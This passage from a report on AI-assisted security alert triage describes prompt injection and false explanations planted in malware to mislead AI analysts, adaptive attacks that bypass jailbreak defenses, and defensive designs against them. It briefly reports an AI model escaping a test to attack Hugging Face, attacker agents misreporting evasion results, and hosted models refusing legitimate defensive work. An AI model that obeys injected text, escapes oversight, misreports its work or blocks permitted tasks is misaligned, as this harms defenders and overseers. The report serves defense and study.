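For Windows programs, *ALIBI* proposes checking the actual signature, comparing the name on the certificate with the claimed publisher, and comparing the file's name, size and version with records of that publisher's products. For Linux programs, the collector can check which software distribution a package came from. For emails, it can look up the claimed sender's real domains, as InjectDefuser does for web pages.

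The fields for an invented program might look like this:

| Claim in the file | Result of the outside check | Field |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known company made the program | The company signs all its products, but this file has no signature | Contradicted |
| The program is a diagnostic tool | No available check can establish its purpose | Unverified |
| The program reads browser settings | The sandbox recorded it doing so | Verified |

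The last row shows that a verified claim does not necessarily indicate a benign program, since spyware also reads browser settings. The field records whether a claim is true, but the model still has to infer what it implies.

Outside checks require someone to maintain the lists of publishers and domains, and running a sandbox takes time and computing power. The checks can also mislead. A genuine signature on a program does not show that another file it loads is safe. Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox, as Skynet did, and may behave differently if it finds them. The collector should therefore report that it observed no suspicious behavior, rather than label the program as verified harmless.

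Choi and colleagues did not test provenance fields, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* offers some indirect support for them. It observes that the defenses that survive adaptive attacks tend to depend on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as provenance.

### When the model returns no usable verdict

Sometimes the model refuses, takes too long, receives only part of an item or returns an answer that the software cannot read. These failures are not evidence that the item is harmless, and an attacker may have caused them deliberately, as UAC-0099 tried to do with GuardBreaker. The pipeline should record the item as unresolved and escalate it.

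Such failures are common even when nobody is attacking the model. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compares 66 configurations, each combining an OpenAI or Anthropic model with a setting for how much reasoning it does. The models examined about 80,000 log records and scored how likely they were to be synthetic, from 0 to 100. Talos had generated all the records, so higher scores were better. Each configuration had five rounds, with the model playing four kinds of analyst in each. The table gives four of the ten best configurations, with the time and cost of a full round.

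| Model and reasoning setting | Median score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 33.7 min | $55.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 16.9 min | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 5.8 min | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 3.2 min | $0.39 |

More reasoning generally cost more but did not always improve scores. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse at every setting above low. Consistency also varied, and one round of GPT-5.6 Sol at the high setting scored only 70.25. The scores are a poor guide to triage accuracy because the test included no real logs, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100.

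In Talos's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required answer format at its low and medium settings, but it returned invalid output in 10 of 27 attempts at high and 15 of 29 at max. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or blocked requests at low or medium, one at high, four at the next setting and five at max. Talos left out Anthropic's Fable because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts.

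Automatic retries can fix some of these failures. When they do not, the system still needs an answer that keeps the rest of the pipeline running. Gazani and colleagues' software returns a prewritten answer when a check blocks an alert. Such an answer must never close the item.

Truncated input is easy to overlook because the model may return a confident verdict on the part it received. Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* warns that the limited context windows of locally run models can affect the results of malware analysis. The collector can measure exactly how much it left out and keep an incomplete item open even if the model judges it benign. It can submit large files in pieces to avoid escalating all of them, but this takes more model calls and could miss behavior that is suspicious only when the pieces are read together.

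Escalation quickly takes up analysts' time. If 5% of the 4,500 daily alerts in SANS Institute's example ended without a usable verdict, analysts would have 225 more to review. At ten minutes each, that would add 37.5 hours of work a day.

### Safety refusals and access for defenders

Malware analysis can look like a request for help with an attack, so model makers' safeguards sometimes block defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion carried out by an autonomous AI agent. It tried to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the first commercial models it tried blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

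Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

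Cisco Talos argues in *The Safety Penalty* that defenders should control their own safeguards. Attackers can choose open-weight models with few restrictions, so it believes strict safeguards on hosted models mainly slow down defenders. It also points out that handing a task to a person when a model refuses it gives an intruder more time.

The opposing concern is that looser safeguards would also help attackers. Anthropic considers cybersecurity especially difficult for safeguards because many capabilities have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, someone who claims to be analyzing malware may be trying to improve it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks of misuse and misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

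Both sides can cite the Hugging Face case. According to *The Safety Penalty*, safeguards slowed the investigation, but the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped a test in which it ran without its usual guardrails.

As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI loosen safeguards for defenders they have vetted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organizations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a wider group of verified users. In August, many defenders were still encountering high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Both companies now offer access in tiers.

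| Program and tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized Access | Authorized attacks that test an organization's defenses | Organizations only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Organizations and individuals |
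| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research and security testing | Organizations and individuals |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that ordinary alert triage needs no special access. Defense Access requires identity verification, secure logins and, with some exceptions, data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days and warns that approved users may still get some refusals. A company needs separate approval to use this access in a product for its customers.

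Talos tested Fable with an account in an earlier version of this program and concluded that it refused too often even with relaxed safeguards. But Fable is not on Anthropic's list of models that the earlier version covered, so the relaxed safeguards may not have applied to it.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general-purpose models, but the models can still refuse. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. In November, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities.

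The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% suggests that a company can remove filters for defenders without making its model much more willing to build attacks. This supports looser safeguards for triage, where a model has to read malicious code but not write it. However, OpenAI does not report how much Blue access reduces refusals in malware analysis, which a SOC would need to know.

A SOC can also automatically send refused items to a less restricted model that it controls, one of the options in *The Safety Penalty*. The two models may judge the same item differently, and the fallback may be easier to mislead. In Koide and colleagues' phishing tests, the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 were much more vulnerable than GPT-5. The fallback can help an analyst understand a refused item, but its benign verdict should not be enough to close the item.

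### Limits on what a model may close

Because a missed attack is usually worse than an unnecessary check, a pipeline can let the model raise an item's severity freely but set conditions for closing it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend allowing a model to advise inaction only when the supporting evidence is explicit and software can check it. For high-severity detections, they would treat the model's output only as advice.

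Code outside the model can enforce a policy of this kind. For example, it might close an item only if

- the model received the complete item and returned a valid benign verdict;
- at least one verified fact supports that verdict;
- screening found no text addressed to an AI;
- a missed attack on the affected computer would not be unusually costly.

The code has to check the evidence as well as the format of the answer. Gazani and colleagues' output check accepts only four actions: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process and doing nothing. This should keep a manipulated model from running arbitrary commands. But if the model wrongly outputs "do nothing", the answer still passes the check because its format is valid.

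The policy should also cover severity downgrades, which can delay a response even if the alert stays open. The SOC can stop the model from lowering the severity that the SOC's detection rules assigned.

Such limits reduce the savings from automation. Khanna and colleagues' system could close 64.8% of benign detections. If closing a case required a verified fact that supported the verdict, and only half of those cases had one, the share would fall to about 32%. A SOC could start with strict conditions and relax them for alert types where regular sampling finds few missed attacks.

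### Second opinions

Another way to prevent wrongful closures is to require two checks to agree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If A means that one check misses a malicious item and B means that the other does, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of malicious items. If their errors are independent, 1% of malicious items get past both. But if the second check misses 60% of the items the first misses, 6% get past both.

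Two models that read the same misleading text may well make correlated errors. In the *ALIBI* experiment, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 judged any of the 35 Windows files benign, so requiring either of them to agree with Gemini would have prevented all 30 wrongful closures. However, GPT rated most of the files less than malicious, so a somewhat weaker second model might have cleared many of the same files. Conventional antivirus software is not fully independent either, since the same alterations hid some programs from Windows Defender.

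Asking one model to play several roles is easier than adding another model. In the Talos comparison, the "threat hunter" role typically scored five points higher than the "detection engineer" role with the same model and settings. Talos suggests that large disagreements between roles may call for human review. Agreement is less informative because the roles share the same model and evidence. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the sandbox record and signature without the program's description of itself.

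Adding a second check also increases false positives if either check can keep an item open. Two independent checks that each flag 5% of harmless items would together flag 9.75% of them, and the SOC would pay to run both.

### Human review when there are too many items

Nearly all of these safeguards send more work to analysts. Ten analysts working eight-hour days and spending ten minutes per alert can review 480 alerts a day. If 4,500 arrive, the pipeline has to resolve the other 89% by itself. If a proper review takes an hour, as Khanna and colleagues estimate, the same team can review only 80, or less than 2%.

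When a SOC escalates more items than its analysts can read, the unread ones give an attacker as much time as wrongly closed ones would, although the SOC at least has a record that nobody has examined them. Sorting the queue by the model's verdict alone would let attackers use their text to control how long an item waits, so the order should also reflect the defender's own severity rating and the importance of the affected computer.

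Analysts can save time by reviewing identical items together, so one decision covers every copy of a phishing email. They should also see the original evidence and its provenance labels beside the model's summary, because a misleading summary could otherwise lead a hurried analyst to make the same mistake as the model.

The SOC can hold an unresolved email or quarantine a file while analysts review it, then release it if it proves harmless. This gives analysts more time but delays some legitimate mail and software. Holding items does not help with an alert about an intruder already active on the network, so analysts should usually handle those alerts first.

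## What detection can and cannot achieve

Even a carefully designed pipeline will sometimes give the wrong verdict. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly identify every computer virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by adding a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

### Cohen's proof

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which can examine any program and always correctly reports whether it is a virus. Somebody else could then write a program P that runs D on P itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

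if D(P) = virus, P stops without infecting anything

if D(P) = not a virus, P infects another program.

Suppose a program P runs a virus detector D on itself and infects another program only if D classifies P as harmless. If D classifies P as a virus, D is wrong because P infects nothing. If D classifies P as harmless, D is wrong because P then infects another program. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

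*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proves that for some viruses, defenders cannot build an error-free detector, even if they have fully analyzed the virus and need to detect only that one. The paper's example can take so many forms that, for any detector, one form contains that detector and behaves contrary to its verdict.

Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that these results show only that every detector must get some inputs wrong. A detector can avoid missing any viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. A useful detector accepts some errors of both kinds and could still be right nearly all the time.

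Which programs a detector gets wrong also matters. Chess and White point out that no user would object if a scanner flagged P, even though P would then do nothing, because P so closely resembles a program that spreads. Real scanners would wrongly flag an enormous number of other programs that nobody has ever written, but users care about mistakes on files that exist. Chess and White thought Cohen's proof was useful in practice mainly because it let experts dismiss any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown, without studying it in detail.

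Security software can watch a program run and block forbidden actions, so a defender does not have to predict everything the program will do. According to Evans, such a monitor could in theory be perfect, but someone would have to define malicious behavior precisely enough to stop all of it without stopping useful software.

That definition is a more serious problem for triage than Cohen's paradox. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the user wanted, or a change the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. Even a complete account of what the program does would not show which it is, and an attacker can exploit that uncertainty with a false explanation. Phishing poses the same problem, since whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on facts outside the email.

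### The NIST proof about fixed safeguards

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The underlying paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), proves something narrower, although the announcement sounds like Cohen's result applied to language models.

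Vassilev considers statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the system is supposed to block. Such a statement is about how far x can be compressed, not about whether it is harmful. Using a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Vassilev argues that for any checker, some true statement of this form has no proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev then concludes in a single sentence that some prompts will evade any policy.

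That last step needs a further argument, because a safeguard can block a prompt without knowing how compressible it is. For example, a safeguard that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, even though it would be no better at proving such statements. The proof therefore does not establish that every set of safeguards lets some attack through. It also covers jailbreaks, not triage. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get forbidden content out of a chatbot.

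NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating safeguards against the ones found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice does not depend on the proof, and experiments with attackers who adapt support it better than the proof does.

### Finding text and knowing that it is false

Cisco Talos is more optimistic about detecting the text that malware authors write for AI analysts. According to Fetterman, such text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". This is partly right. Code can be obfuscated and still run, but text can influence a model only if the model can read it. Other software can then search for that text too, as long as it searches everything the model receives, including any text in screenshots. The search is easier when attackers copy each other's text. A rule that looked for FRUITSHELL's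 exact note to AI models would also have caught the nine scripts that reused it.

Software may fail to recognize an injection even when it can search the text. In Gazani and colleagues' test, fixed rules caught three of 20 planted injections, although all 20 were readable.

Talos's claim is also limited to embedded instructions, which stand out because most programs have no reason to contain them. The false explanation in *ALIBI* contained no instructions and read like the product documentation found in much legitimate software. A search could find every such passage but would not show which were false.

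Fetterman advises building AI tools to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This would not stop a false explanation from misleading the tool, because the attacker wants the tool to treat it as evidence.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A defense may score well against a fixed set of attacks only because its developers have corrected the failures those attacks revealed, and a real attacker can try something else. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attackers had bypassed 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

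Retrying helps even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A defense that stops 95% of attempts would therefore let at least one of 20 through with a probability of 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make a large difference. In Canale's results with simulated alerts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismissed 22% of attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. If every attempt had the same independent chance, it would have dismissed 86% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and the same calculation predicts about half within four, but the rate did not rise at all. Some attacks were apparently easy to explain away, while others stayed suspicious however the attacker described them. The samples were small, but these gaps are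 a reason to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from a single one.

Revising works best for an attacker who can run the defender's product on their own machine and see the result of every attempt.

### AI agents that tested malware

In 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker doing this with help from AI agents. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the attacker's laboratory for testing malware against endpoint products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. These products watch individual computers for malicious activity. The attacker set up separate virtual machines for the Sophos and CrowdStrike products, and another with no endpoint product for comparison. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. People still directed the work and reviewed the results.

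The attacker's AI agents first reported a high failure rate. After repeated revisions, they reported that nearly all of the attacker's almost 80 software modules could evade the security products. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, says the company lacks the data to fully explain the discrepancy. He thinks hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, probably contributed. Attackers who rely on AI agents may therefore also have to check the agents' conclusions.

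The gain in speed seems more certain than the success rate. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) estimates that the agents cut weeks of revision to days. It also confirms that the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, so the doubtful test results do not mean the operation was harmless.

The case is evidence about how quickly attackers can retry, but not about how easily text can mislead a triage model. It is also hard to know how common such laboratories are. Sophos could study this one because the attacker's development files were on a device it could examine, but it believes AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security products collect. The attacker's testing exposed the operation because the malicious files set off alerts on the test machine, which was registered under a Sophos customer's account.

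### What conventional detection still caught

Unit 42's study of 405 AI-related malware samples gives some idea of how well existing defenses work against such malware in real attacks. All 12 samples that appeared on customers' computers raised alerts, and McBroom reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample directed at a customer. The products used familiar methods: running files in a sandbox, monitoring behavior, looking for unusual signatures, and measuring how random a file's contents look, which can reveal hidden code.

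The most widespread sample posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organizations. It was signed with a certificate issued to a company, which initially kept static checks from flagging it. It still looked suspicious because few other programs in the affected organizations came from the same signer and the file's contents looked almost completely random. The sandbox then provided the verdict that led to a block. Software could verify the signature, but the signature was still misleading. The defenders' records of which signers were common helped correct the mistake, and an attacker cannot change those records by editing a file.

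The perfect score of 12 detections out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. That figure assumes the samples were independent, but seven of them were variants of the same ransomware. Unit 42 drew its samples from its own analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research, so it could not include malware that nobody had noticed yet. The endpoint data ended in June 2025, more than a year before the study appeared. Most importantly for triage, the study did not test whether text in a file could mislead an AI analyst.

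Another security company, Arctic Wolf, found that 39% of the AI-assisted malware it analyzed went undetected by signature-based antivirus software when it was collected. It adds that defenders with several layers of monitoring could still detect the malware's behavior. The two companies' findings are compatible. Signature-based software looks for patterns from known malware, which newly written code may not contain, but the new code still has to do something harmful to be useful to the attacker.

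### Advantages on each side

Attackers choose when to strike, can retry after a failure and can reuse whatever works. AI agents make each of these easier. Attackers can also change the text of an attack with almost no effort. If many organizations rely on the same triage model, a false explanation that misleads the model at one organization may work at the others.

Defenders' main advantage is that they can observe what malware does. Cohen recognized in 1987 that an attacker who knew a detector's alarm threshold could design a virus to stay below it. But a defender could set the threshold low enough to slow the virus without hindering ordinary users. Today, an intruder who copies files slowly to avoid an alert also gives defenders more time to notice.

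This advantage is smaller when the harm happens quickly. A program that steals saved passwords may finish before monitoring software recognizes it, so a sandbox run before delivery is worth the delay. Phishing may not involve any malicious program on the victim's computer. If an employee types a password into a fake page, the first sign the company can observe may be a stranger logging in.

When the vendor of a shared triage service discovers a new false explanation, it can update the system for every customer at once, then rescan old items for the same text. But those customers also share any weakness the vendor has not found. Cohen saw a similar danger in identical defenses and thought it sensible to use a variety. A SOC can add variety by combining a shared triage model with checks of its own, such as records of which programs its computers normally run.

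Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, and each retry makes an investigation more likely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of prompting an investigation, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of prompting at least one. Attackers can avoid this by testing where no defender is watching, but their results may not carry over to a real SOC with different instructions and evidence. Defenders learn nothing from successful attempts unless somebody later examines the items the system closed.

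NIST describes the goal as making new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. Blocking false explanations one by one will not achieve this, because an attacker can write a new one in minutes. Requiring a verified fact before closing an item hinders attackers much more, since they may then have to obtain a signing certificate or change how the malware works.
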